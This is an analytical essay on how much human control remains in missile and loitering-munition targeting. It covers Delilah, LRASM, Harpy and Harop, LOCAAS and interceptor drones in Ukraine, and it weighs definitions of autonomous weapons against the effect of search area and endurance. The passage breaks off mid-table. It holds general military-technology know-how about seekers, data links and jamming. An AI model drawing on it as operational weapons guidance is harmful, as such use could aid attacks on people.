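*Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements* (2000), by the Lockheed Martin engineers St. John and Hester, simulated such shots for a much shorter-ranged missile, at distances of up to 18 km. Drift in the missile's navigation hardly mattered. With moving targets, small errors in measured speed and direction made the target's predicted position less accurate with every second after detection, and the target could also turn. The paper concluded that a missile could hit a moving target at very long range without an update only if it had a long-range sensor.

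The two remedies are to update the missile in flight or to give it a better sensor. Updates keep the missile connected to people, or at least to a network that people run, while a better sensor works without human involvement.

### Missiles that fly to a fixed place

Striking a bridge requires neither remedy. Planners enter its coordinates and a route, and a cruise missile flies there by satellite navigation or by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The simplest of these missiles never search for a target. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, counts such a missile as semi-autonomous even if it has no radio link, because a person has already chosen the specific target (Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*), and few people object to that.

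As in Visser's case, though, nobody checks the target again during the flight, so the missile strikes even if a family has moved in. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) notes that cruise missiles can fly for several hours, so controllers have to judge the likely harm to civilians beforehand from the kind of target and its location. Controllers can use a link to send the Block IV version of the US Tomahawk to a different target in flight, but somebody first has to find out that conditions at the original target have changed.

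### Delilah: an operator looks before the attack

Delilah began as an Israeli air-launched decoy. CSIS's *Delilah* traces the decoy's conversion into a weapon to the 1973 war, in which Egyptian and Syrian air defences shot down many Israeli aircraft. The missile entered service in the early 1990s, but Israel kept describing it as a decoy for years.

Before launching Delilah, the crew programs a route and a search area, usually with a particular target in mind. The missile flies the route by itself, using satellite and inertial navigation. Near the target, it sends live video to an operator, usually in the fighter that launched it. The operator can pick out the target, choose the point to hit and approve the attack. If the picture is unclear or doesn't match what the crew expected, the operator can order the missile to circle back and approach from a different angle, according to Defense Update's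 *Delilah*.

The operator can search for a truck that has moved, and can also decline to attack something that just happens to be there. Because Delilah can loiter, the operator doesn't have to decide on the first pass. CSIS suggests that the missile may be able to stay overhead for up to several hours, but this is a guess based on similar Israeli weapons.

The maker gives a diving speed of Mach 0.85, or about 290 metres a second near the ground. Assuming the final dive starts 3 km from the target, it lasts about ten seconds after the operator commits. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the operator can still call off the attack during the dive.

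Elbit's descriptions are also vague about what happens without the operator. The current product page, Elbit Systems' *Delilah*, advertises "real-time man-in-the-loop control". A 2019 brochure, Elbit Systems' *Delilah Series of Air-Launched Advanced Stand-off Missiles*, describes a preprogrammed mission with an "override capability for target selection and final attack approval". An override suggests that the missile can carry out its program if nobody intervenes, but approval suggests that it has to wait for the operator. If jamming cuts the link, a missile that needs no approval would continue its attack like an ordinary cruise missile, while one that needs approval would not attack. Perhaps the crew can choose between the two before take-off, but Elbit doesn't say.

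Delilah's best-known use was in the 2006 Lebanon war. An Israeli officer told Defense Update that Delilahs had tracked trucks carrying rockets from Syria to Hezbollah and destroyed them inside Lebanon. CSIS describes the target more carefully, as a convoy of trucks suspected of carrying weapons. Video can show an operator that a vehicle is a truck and whether people are standing next to it, but usually not what is under the cover. To identify the cargo, the operator depended on whoever had watched the trucks being loaded, just as the J-10C pilot depended on whoever had labelled the track.

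Israel reportedly fired Delilahs at Syrian air defences in 2018 and used them again in the 2026 war with Iran. Little is public about what the operators saw in either case or how often they called off an attack. The number of attacks called off would be the best evidence of how useful the late check is.

The same Israeli officer called Delilah expensive and said the air force saved it for targets that justified the cost. The missile also needs a working link and someone free to watch the video.

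### LRASM: a missile that looks for one ship

LRASM's American designers didn't want to depend on the link. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the missile with the US Navy's research office from the JASSM-ER, the missile in Visser's example of a strike on a building. Lockheed Martin builds LRASM. Ships with good air defences are hard to attack from close by, and the aircraft and satellites that could track a ship for a distant shooter may not be available in a war with a capable enemy. The designers therefore tried St. John and Hester's second remedy, a better sensor.

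On 27 August 2013, a B-1 bomber released the first LRASM prototype off the coast of southern California. The missile followed a planned route for about half the distance and then switched to "autonomous guidance", according to DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013). It detected a moving, uncrewed target ship about 80 metres long and hit it with a dummy warhead. Markoff's *New York Times* article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (2014) describes a test in autumn 2013, probably the second of the two that year, in which the missile cut contact with its operators halfway to its destination and then "decided which of three ships to attack".

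The operational missile has a data link and can receive updates in flight. According to Hindustan Times' *US B-2 bombers equipped with LRASM*, the missile navigates to a designated area, changes course if it detects enemy defences, and compares the ships it finds with a stored library. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* says the software lets the missile use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets", so the crew doesn't need to know exactly where the ship is, as long as they can tell the missile which ship to look for.

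The missile's behavior if that ship has gone is not public. If the missile counts as semi-autonomous under US policy, it shouldn't attack the next-best ship, because nobody selected that one. It would then either search until it runs out of fuel or stop searching earlier.

| Weapon | What people specify before launch | What the missile does by itself | If the expected target is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
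| Cruise missile against a fixed target | A place and a route | Flies to the place | Hits the place anyway, unless someone redirects it |
| Delilah | A route and an area, usually with a target in mind | Flies the route, sends video, and follows the target that the operator marks | The operator can wait, look again, pick another target or give up |
| LRASM | A ship and roughly where it is | Avoids defences, searches, and matches what it finds to the ship | Not public, but US policy rules out a target that nobody selected |

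The US military is putting LRASM on more aircraft. In June 2026 a B-2 stealth bomber fired one at the former USS *Juneau*, a retired US warship, in an exercise north of the Mariana Islands. This was the first public confirmation that the B-2 could use the missile (D'Urso (2026), *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX*). In October, *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles* (Newdick (2026)) reported that the B-52 would carry it too, which would give the missile to all three US bomber types. The Air Force didn't say whether the missile fired in June received updates in flight. The publicly known firings seem to be tests and exercises, so there is no combat case to examine.

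### Who selected the ship?

DARPA called LRASM "autonomous" in 2013. A later programme page, DARPA's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*, calls it "semi-autonomous", and the Navy uses the same term for the missile's guidance software. The 2013 press release may have used the word loosely. But the label matters because an autonomous weapon would have needed extra approval from senior officials.

The argument for calling the missile "semi-autonomous" is that a person chose the ship and the missile only finds it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that a person activates after choosing its target, and an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own target after a person activates it (Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). By this definition, a missile sent to sink a particular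 destroyer is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its search.

Scharre and Horowitz add that homing weapons have given people more control over war, because they are more likely to hit the target a person chose. Better recognition software could continue this trend. They also point to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submariners fired it at a ship they had already found. If the Wren was an autonomous weapon, navies have had such weapons for eighty years, and the current alarm about them is hard to explain.

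Gubrud (2015), who wants a ban on weapons like LRASM, argued the opposite in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In Gubrud's view, when a missile finds several ships and steers at one of them, its software has selected a target as the US directive uses the term, because the person chose only a description and the software decided which ship fitted it. The software does this by calculating from noisy sensor data how well each ship matches the description, and the threshold for attacking must be below certainty, or the missile would never attack anything.

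Gubrud is right that there is a decision here and that it can go wrong. If it does, the missile could hit a cruise liner that happens to be in the area. A person can set the threshold in advance, and Britton and colleagues proposed software that would report its confidence in a match so that the rules of engagement could specify how much was enough. But setting a threshold is a choice about errors in general, made without anyone looking at the actual liner.

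His own definition, however, covers the AIM-120 and most other homing missiles, because it counts a weapon as autonomous as soon as it can finish an attack without further human action. He accepts this and proposes a list of exemptions, but then how a weapon is treated depends mostly on the list rather than the definition.

Work's test is too easy to pass, because someone could choose a destroyer as the target, give the missile a vast area of sea to search, and still have chosen the target first. US policy sets a better limit for fire-and-forget missiles, which is that only the selected target should be in the acquisition basket. Scharre and Horowitz add that this requires a narrow field of view and a short search. Whether LRASM meets this condition therefore depends on how much sea it has to search, which depends on how old its information about the target is.

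### Search area and the last update

The figures below come from an invented example, with round numbers:

- The ship is 500 km away at launch, and the missile flies at 250 metres a second, so the flight takes 2,000 seconds (33 minutes).
- The ship can sail at up to 15 metres a second (29 knots) in any direction.
- There is one other ship for every 500 square kilometres of sea, scattered at random.
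- The missile searches everywhere the ship could have gone.

When the ship's last known position is 2,000 seconds old, the ship can be up to 30 km away from it, anywhere within a circle of about 2,830 square kilometres.

| Age of the last known position on arrival | Search area | Other ships expected in it | Chance that the target is alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 seconds (already 20 minutes old at launch) | 7,240 km² | 14 | Practically none |
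| 2,000 seconds (correct at launch) | 2,830 km² | 6 | Less than 1% |
| 1,000 seconds (an update halfway) | 707 km² | 1.4 | 24% |
| 200 seconds (an update 50 km from the target) | 28 km² | 0.06 | About 95% |

The missile and the order to fire are the same in every row, and only the age of the information differs. In the last row the missile hardly needs to recognise anything, because whatever it finds is almost certainly the ship that someone chose, and the Wren comparison holds. In the first two rows there are half a dozen or more other ships around the missile, and the outcome depends on its software.

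Merchant ships follow lanes and warships sail in groups, so a destroyer is likely to have similar ships close by. Hitting a neighboring enemy destroyer instead of the chosen one would be an unintended engagement, but normally still a lawful attack. Hitting a ferry would be far worse, though a ferry should be easier to tell apart from a destroyer.

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s weakens the case for calling LRASM semi-autonomous. It flew towards an enemy ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch (the circle in the table). Work classifies it as autonomous, even though the crew fired it at a particular ship. Scharre does too, and relays naval officers' account that the US Navy withdrew it because crews had no good way of knowing where to send it. The US definitions don't consider a weapon's sophistication,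 so an LRASM that gets no updates and has 2,830 square kilometres to search looks a lot like the old Tomahawk.

If LRASM can tell ships apart, the crew's choice of a particular ship still matters at the end of the flight. That seems a reasonable distinction, but it makes the classification depend on how well the software works, which outsiders can't check. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in 2017 that limited testing had been "partially successful", and kept the details of problems with the simulations classified. The missile hit its moving target ship in that year's test, but these results are now old.

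In the 1990s the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small missile that would search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers and destroy anything matching its target library. It worked in tests, but according to Work the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew. A data link would have helped, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit. The circle for the LRASM without updates is about 18 times as large as the LOCAAS search area, although the open sea holds far fewer objects than a battlefield. The Navy has dropped a plan to let LRASM attack targets on land and is working on the missile's range and target library, according to TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*.

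A longer range gives the target ship more time to move. The next version, the C-3, is to reach about 1,600 km, nearly twice as far as the previous one, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025). At the speeds in the example, the missile would take 107 minutes to fly that far, and without an update the ship could be anywhere in 29,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Belgium. The Navy is buying both remedies, as the C-3 is also to exchange data with satellites and use AI to tell targets apart. If the satellite link works, someone could confirm or change the target well into the flight, as Delilah's operators can, though perhaps without the video. If the link fails on a 1,600 km flight, the software will have to search about ten times as much sea as in the 500 km example.

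## Harpy and Harop: loitering munitions against air defences

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that hunts for radars, mainly those that surface-to-air missile batteries use to find and follow aircraft. Someone who launches a Harpy may have no particular target in mind, whereas an LRASM crew starts with a particular ship. If Harpy destroys a radar, or the radar's crew keeps it off for fear of attack, aircraft can fly in the area more safely.

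Israel began developing Harpy in the 1980s. Its maker, the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has sold it to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Most makers of loitering munitions avoid such language and stress that a person approves each attack.

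### What the user decides and what stays open

Before launch, the user enters a route or coordinates for the area that Harpy will patrol and stores the kinds of radar signal that count as a target. The launch time and fuel supply determine when an attack can happen. After launch, no one has to approve the attack. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), Harpy flies to the area by itself, searches for matching signals, and when it finds one, homes in on the source and dives. If the radar switches off, Harpy can break off the attack and go back to patrolling.

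The user therefore doesn't know which radar Harpy will hit, exactly where, or when. Paul Scharre, quoted by Bode and Watts, writes that the user decides to destroy any enemy radars in a general area, but "the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it targets". Once Harpy is on patrol, the enemy radar crew may have the most influence over it, because they can end its dive by switching off the radar. IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s that would let someone designate targets remotely, but the brochure still advertises "Fire and Forget", and it is unclear which customers have the link.

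Under the US definitions, Harpy looks clearly like an autonomous weapon, since "any radar of these types" is a general type of target and not a particular group. Scharre and Horowitz's comparison with older homing weapons doesn't fit it well, because the submariners who fired the Wren torpedo had already found a ship, while IAI advertises that a user can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". A careful user could still launch one at a battery that had just fired from a known position, which would make it much like an ordinary anti-radar missile. As with the AIM-120, whether Harpy counts as autonomous depends partly on how people use it.

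If no radar switches on, the newer Harpy NG can attack a secondary target or ditch in an area the user designated, according to Watts and Bode. If the secondary target is a fixed location, Harpy NG ends its flight like a cruise missile, but hours may have passed since anyone looked at the location.

### Nine hours in the air

According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016), the original Harpy could fly for six hours at up to 185 km an hour, and Harpy NG can fly for nine hours. StrategyPage is not the best source on this weapon, since it says Harpy has a video camera, which other descriptions attribute only to a different model. But IAI also gives nine hours for Harpy NG.

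If the patrol area is 200 km from the launcher, the flight there takes about 65 minutes at that speed, which leaves the original Harpy nearly five hours over the area and the Harpy NG nearly eight. By comparison, the PL-15 in the earlier example hit or missed within 200 seconds, and a Delilah flying its full range needs about 21 minutes. A commander who launches a Harpy NG at 8 p.m. may be responsible for an attack at 5 a.m. the next day.

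The user may know the area very well at launch. Intelligence officers may have checked that no friendly unit is there, that nearby airports are closed and that the only radars belong to the enemy. That knowledge becomes less reliable with every hour. A friendly column moving at 20 km an hour can cover 100 km in five hours, and an enemy battery can move into a town.

Suppose that there is a 2 percent chance each hour that a wrong emitter with a matching signal turns up in the area. If nothing has drawn the munition away earlier, the chance that one has turned up is:

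- 1 percent in a half-hour patrol
- 9 percent over the original Harpy's patrol
- 15 percent over Harpy NG's patrol

The 2 percent rate is invented. It would be lower over an empty desert and could be much higher near a moving front. At 10 percent an hour, Harpy NG's figure would be 57 percent.

Harpy is useful because it can patrol for a long time. A radar crew can switch off and wait if it knows an anti-radar missile will fall to earth within minutes, but few batteries can protect anything with their radars off all night. During a long patrol, however, the user's information about the area goes out of date. A data link could update it, if somebody used the link to check the area and could call the munition off.

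### Is a radar a safe target for a machine?

Defenders of Harpy usually argue that it attacks only radars, which are military objects by nature. The law of war distinguishes these from objects that become military through their location, purpose or use, such as a bridge used by an army. Bode and Watts, who want strict limits on these weapons, accept part of the argument. They think it may be reasonable for software to treat armoured vehicles as military, because civilians rarely drive them, but not bridges or people. Like the International Committee of the Red Cross, they would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature.

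A radar that guides missiles seems an even better candidate for autonomous targeting than an armoured vehicle, because civilians have no use for one and its signal identifies it. Harpy's seeker receives this signal, which the enemy transmits on purpose, so it avoids the problem of distinguishing a tank from a tractor on camera in bad light.

But airports, weather services and merchant ships also use radar. The argument therefore holds only for certain types of radar, and only if the seeker can tell them from the rest. Bode and Watts describe the seeker as matching signals to "prespecified frequency bands". Civil and military radars share many parts of the radio spectrum, so a match on frequency alone would be weak evidence that a radar is military. IAI advertises that Harpy also identifies its targets, and the seeker may well use finer features of the signal, but outsiders can't check how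 often it gets this wrong. Some radars also serve both civil air traffic and an air force. Such a radar may be a lawful target because of its use at the time, which someone has to judge from facts that are not in the signal.

Even a perfect match identifies only the radar's model, not who is operating it. Armies capture equipment and use it, and enemies often buy from the same supplier. Armenia and Azerbaijan both owned versions of the Russian S-300 air-defence system when they went to war in 2020, and Russia and Ukraine have both relied on Soviet-designed batteries. In such a war, a Harpy user has to rely on the patrol area to separate friendly radars from enemy ones, which is safe only as long as friendly batteries stay out of it. An IFF query wouldn't help, because IFF is for aircraft and a ground radar doesn't answer it.

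A radar that is a lawful target may stand next to a block of flats. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage before an attack, but a radar signal does not contain the information needed to do this. Harpy's warhead is fairly small, with about 23 kg of explosive according to StrategyPage, but it can kill people in the street. If the user chose an empty area and the battery has since moved into a village, the munition cannot detect that civilians are now nearby.

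So the argument helps establish what the object is, provided that the stored radar types are purely military, but it gives little help on whose radar it is or who is near it. The user can answer those questions in advance only for a small area and a short time, so limits on area and patrol time seem more important than a limit on the type of target.

### The vehicle hunter that the Pentagon cancelled

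The US Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), by comparison, would have searched for a much less distinctive target. It was a 45 kg munition with a small jet engine that aircraft would release to look for vehicles on the ground. It could patrol for about 30 minutes at roughly 230 metres, scanning the ground with a laser and comparing the shapes it found with stored ones. In March 2003 a complete LOCAAS found and destroyed a target by itself for the first time, according to *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, an online reference page last updated in 2006.

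Its maker, Lockheed Martin, then added a two-way satellite link to allow human intervention, because attacking without that possibility was undesirable in many tactical situations, according to the same page. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a later flight of more than 40 nautical miles (74 km) in 15 minutes, in which the munition searched for targets, identified them and reported them to an operator. In one test, the operator redirected the munition to a different, moving target, according to Aerospace News.

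The Pentagon still cancelled the programme, as Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records. The best public explanation remains Work's, that leaders feared hitting the wrong target and saw drawbacks in a data link. The tests showed that the link worked, though, so the objection to it must have been that it wasn't worth the price, wouldn't survive in a real war, or came too late. Work was also recalling events from years earlier, and money may have mattered more than he suggests.

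If Work is right, the Pentagon turned down a weapon that would have searched for half an hour, while several air forces bought one that searches for hours. The type of target probably accounts for much of the difference. A missile launcher with its engine off is a large truck with tubes on top, which a laser scan can confuse with other large trucks. A working radar is easier to recognise. This gives some support to the argument from target type, although Harpy's buyers may also have been more willing to take the risk.

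### Harop: a camera and an operator

IAI took a different approach with its next large loitering munition, Harop, which it unveiled in 2009. Harop has a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours, about the same as Harpy NG, but it carries a day-and-night camera and a two-way data link. IAI describes it as having a human in the loop.

Harop flies by itself to a holding area and circles there. An operator on the ground then sends it towards the target area, watches its video, picks a target and orders the attack. Harop follows the target and dives. If something changes, the operator can abort the dive and attack again later with the same munition. Bode and Watts count four points of control: choosing the area, changing the flight path, inspecting the target before approval, and calling off the attack.

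Harop gives its operator much the same late check as Delilah, with more time to use it. The operator can watch a battery for an hour to see whether civilians come and go, and can also attack a radar that has been switched off, which Harpy can't find.

Inspecting the target and calling off the attack both need a working link, and links are least reliable near strong air defences, where the enemy is likely to be jamming. What happens when the link fails depends on the moment:

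- **Before the operator has approved a target.** Harop could keep circling until the link returns or the fuel runs out. It could also attack a radar by itself, if it has that ability and the user has allowed it.
- **After approval, during the dive.** Harop presumably carries on towards the target it is following, and the operator can no longer stop it.

Whether Harop can attack radars without an operator is disputed. Bode and Watts cite an analyst who says it homes in on radars autonomously, though IAI's description doesn't mention this. They suggest that it may have the ability but that its users currently keep a person in the loop. If so, a Harop that lost its link could attack radars on its own, as Harpy does, and the safeguard would depend on a setting that outsiders can't see. Bode and Watts recommend that loitering munitions deactivate or destroy themselves when the connection breaks.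 An air force would object that an enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming it. Vulnerability to jamming is also the main military argument for giving such weapons more autonomy.

IAI sells the smaller Mini Harpy, which has a radar seeker and a camera, as "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop). Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes it as a combination of Harpy and Harop. An IAI executive said that it was for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. An operator can hardly look at a video, judge the surroundings and approve an attack in that time, so the automatic mode is most tempting against these targets. The camera lets the operator check the target and approve an attack after the radar goes quiet, provided the vehicle is still in view.

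### Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used Harops in its six-week war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020. Bode and Watts cite a video from October that seems to show one destroying a radar from an Armenian S-300 battery. They also cite reports that Azerbaijan converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the batteries switched on their radars, Harops reportedly attacked them.

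If those reports are right, the Azerbaijani planners knew far more than the user of a Harpy on a nine-hour patrol, because they had decided roughly when and where the radars would come on. They could have their munitions in place a few minutes before. Such a plan would also limit the uncertainty with a weapon that needs no operator's approval.

Most of the evidence comes from Azerbaijan, which was winning the war. It praised the Israeli drones as "very effective", and strike videos show hits far more often than misses. Armenia objected to the supply of the weapons and recalled its ambassador from Israel in the first days of the war. Neither country's position shows whether an operator approved each attack, and Bode and Watts conclude that the quality of human control in the war is uncertain.

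A more disturbing case came earlier, during fighting in April 2016, when a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. *Time* magazine later suggested that they might be the first people killed by a "killer robot". That seems unlikely. A bus sends out no radar signal, so Harpy could not have attacked it, and Harop's operator probably picked it out on the video. The camera and the operator make Harop safer to use against radars, but they also let it hit a wider range of things, and whether a bus is a lawful target depends on who is inside.

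### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The drone phase of the May 2025 conflict began within a day of the fighter battle. On 8 May, India's defence ministry announced that its forces had targeted air-defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan. It said it had "reliably learnt" that a system at Lahore was out of action. The ministry presented the attacks as a response to Pakistani drones and missiles aimed at Indian military sites the night before.

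Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, identified the Indian drones as Israeli-made Harops and said Pakistan had brought down 25 of them. He acknowledged that one had hit a military target near Lahore and wounded four soldiers, and said a civilian had died in Sindh province. On 9 May India accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones across the border overnight, which Pakistan denied at the time. India said it had responded by sending armed drones against four air-defence sites, and that one of the drones had destroyed a radar.

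India's list of hits and Pakistan's list of shootdowns could both be roughly true if India launched dozens of drones and a few got through. A slow propeller-driven drone is a fairly easy target once a crew has seen it. But each side had reasons to exaggerate, and nobody independent has confirmed the number of drones or the damage to the Lahore system. A battery that is "out of action" may have lost its radar, or its crew may have switched it off, which for a few hours can be almost as useful to an attacking air force as damaging it.

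India has bought both Harpy and Harop, and its announcements on those days didn't name the weapon, so it is unknown whether a person selected the targets. Somebody in India would have looked at a picture of each radar before the dive if the drones were Harops under an operator's control, but not if they were Harpys or Harops working by themselves. The difference matters particularly in Lahore, a city of more than ten million people where air-defence sites and homes can be close together. Public accounts don't establish whether the civilian death in Sindh came from a deliberate attack, a malfunction or falling wreckage from a drone that Pakistani gunners had hit.

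### Bode and Watts, and what defenders reply

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, have made the most detailed case against current practice. Their 2023 study covers 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired, and examines the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine in detail.

In a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions have already set bad precedents for human control. Of the 24 munitions they studied, they found that most are advertised as keeping a person in the loop, but many seem to have an unused ability to find and attack targets without one. Early loitering munitions hunted radars, whereas 14 of the 24 can attack people and makers advertise 18 for use in towns. Bode and Watts worry that operators under fire will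 trust whatever the software proposes, and that the weapons' long range and endurance make it harder to predict where they will strike. They want states to agree on binding rules that require a person to assess each attack, limit the area and duration of a mission, and ban machine learning in targeting.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that simply putting a person at the end of the process can produce a check that is "ornamental rather than meaningful". The warning applies to Harop, whose safeguard depends on the quality of the operator's video and the time available to study it.

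The 2023 study is less convincing when it compares loitering munitions with inaccurate explosive weapons on the grounds that, at launch, the impact could be anywhere within a radius of up to 50 km. A stray rocket hits whatever is underneath it, while a loitering munition that works properly hits one object that matched a description. The danger is instead that the description is wrong or out of date.

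Defenders reply that none of this is new. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* places loitering munitions in a long line of weapons with autonomous guidance, from the AIM-120 to the Javelin anti-tank missile, which armed forces have used for decades. Bode and Watts anticipate this argument and answer that ordinary homing missiles can search only briefly and over a small area. Their answer seems right for Harpy, but it is weaker for a small munition that a soldier steers by video to a target a few kilometres away, since that soldier may see more than a mortar crew could. Bode and Watts themselves cite researchers who think the ability to wait may help users tell combatants from civilians.

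The other reply is that a person approves the attacks anyway, and that critics have confused what the weapons can do with how they are used. The standard example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that a United Nations panel suggested in 2021 had attacked fighters in Libya without a link to an operator. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, objects that the panel had no evidence for this and that the manufacturer says an operator must order each attack. An engineer who worked on the Kargu privately confirmed the manufacturer's account to the paper's author. The objection to the panel's evidence is strong, but the engineer's word is weaker support because the company has an interest in that account.

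Neither side can prove much about how these weapons are actually used. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in April 2023, Watts conceded that researchers generally can't tell whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon, because they can't verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. The videos from Nagorno-Karabakh show what a munition hit, but not who, if anyone, approved the attack.

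## Attack drones and interceptor drones over Ukraine

Ukrainian air-defence crews face hundreds of drones in a single night, far more than the few circling munitions that may threaten a radar crew hunted by Harpy for hours. Most of the drones fly to a place that someone in Russia chose before launch. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, or nearly 24 drones for every missile, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

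The Shahed is an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven attack drone that Russia now builds under the name Geran. In the basic version, a crew enters a route and target coordinates, and the drone flies there and explodes. Humans control it the way they control a cruise missile, though it is slower and much cheaper. The defenders face harder decisions, because they have only minutes to find each drone and choose what to shoot it down with.

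### From propellers to jets

Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October 2026, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*, which summarises data from the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua. The busiest month was May, with 8,100. In June Russia began using large numbers of jet-powered drones, which fly much faster. It launched about 350 of these that month and 1,500 in July. Total launches fell from an average of about 6,100 a month in the first half of the year to about 5,300 from July to October, but Ukraine began shooting down fewer of the drones.

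Ukraine's General Staff counted 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026 and reported destroying 4,859, or 75 percent, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). It gave separate rates of 89 percent for conventional drones and 66 percent for jet-powered ones. Those rates imply that about 60 percent of the drones, some 3,900, were jet-powered.

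The last week of November was similar. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that 1,126 of just over 1,900 drones, a total that includes decoys, were jet-powered. The defenders stopped 77 percent of the jets and 91 percent of the rest, so about 255 jets and 70 other drones got through.

These figures come from one side, and outsiders can't check them. The gap between jets and propeller drones is probably real, though, because a military that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to publish a rate of 66 percent. Ukraine also sends large numbers of drones at Russia. Russia's defence ministry says it shot down 15,800 of them in November, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). That count excludes drones that reached their targets.

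### Why missiles are not enough

A missile for the American Patriot system costs more than $3 million, while Russia can build a Shahed for as little as $35,000. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) puts the cost ratio at about 85 to 1. Firing one Patriot missile at every drone in that November week would have cost Ukraine about $5.7 billion.

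Missile production is also a limit. UNIAN's *Украинские дроны P1-Sun перехватили более 3000 "Шахедов" с начала 2026 года* (2026) reports that Hanna Hvozdyar, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said no country could produce enough air-defence missiles to stop everything Russia launches. Patriots are also among Ukraine's few defences against ballistic missiles, which gun crews and interceptor drones can't stop. A commander who fires a Patriot at a Shahed may not have one left for a ballistic missile an hour later.

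Guns are much cheaper, but they can only hit drones at short range. In 24 Kanal's *Дроны-перехватчики сбивают почти половину "Шахедов"*, Colonel Yuriy Cherevashenko, a Ukrainian air force commander, says crews use interceptor drones when sending a fighter would cost too much and mobile gun teams can't reach the target. In May 2026 he said interceptor drones accounted for about 40 percent of all the aerial targets that Ukraine destroyed.

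Russia's jet drones have partly undone this solution. Many interceptor drones are too slow to catch them, and Ukraine's F-16s, Mirages and MiG-29s now play a key role against them, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. Using fighters brings back the missile shortage and puts crewed aircraft among fast drones at night. The American jets lost over Kuwait and near Hormuz went down in airspace where allied fighters were hunting drones.

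### How a crew shoots down a Shahed

An interceptor drone is usually a small quadcopter or fixed-wing aircraft that costs $3,000 to $5,000. One well-known model, the Sting, reportedly flies at more than 300 km/h and can operate up to about 25 km from its crew.

Radars and acoustic sensors detect the Shahed, and software combines their data to show the crew where to send an interceptor. The crew works under a regional air-defence command that coordinates interceptors with fighters and missile batteries, so someone above the pilot has a say in which weapon is used against which target. The pilot launches the interceptor and steers it by hand towards the track, watching a video feed. Once the Shahed appears on camera, the pilot chases it and either rams it with the interceptor or sets off a charge close by.

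In March 2026 this work was still mostly manual. Phoenix, the call sign of a drone commander in Ukraine's National Guard, told Military Times that his pilots seldom relied on AI features, which "sometimes … just aren't working", and that he wanted better radar.

Software now controls some drones at the end of the chase. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the drone keeps it in the centre of the picture and steers into it. This helps because the video feed is slightly delayed, so a pilot can easily miss a small moving target in the last second or two.

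Some newer systems automate more of the interception. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced one that automates "95% of the entire interception process", according to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. The operator watches the targets move on a display, selects one and gives the command to strike. The drone then flies to the target, recognises the Shahed and locks on by itself. Fedorov said the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region.

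When another interceptor, the P1-Sun Long, was demonstrated for the *New York Times*, its software spotted a mock Shahed well before the pilot did, according to UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами*. The operator then confirmed the attack and the drone steered itself. The crew of a third interceptor, the Zirka, which has shot down a Russian jet drone, mostly manages the closing speed, according to Zoria (2026) in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*.

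| Step | Most crews in early 2026 | The most automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack drone | Radars and acoustic sensors | The same |
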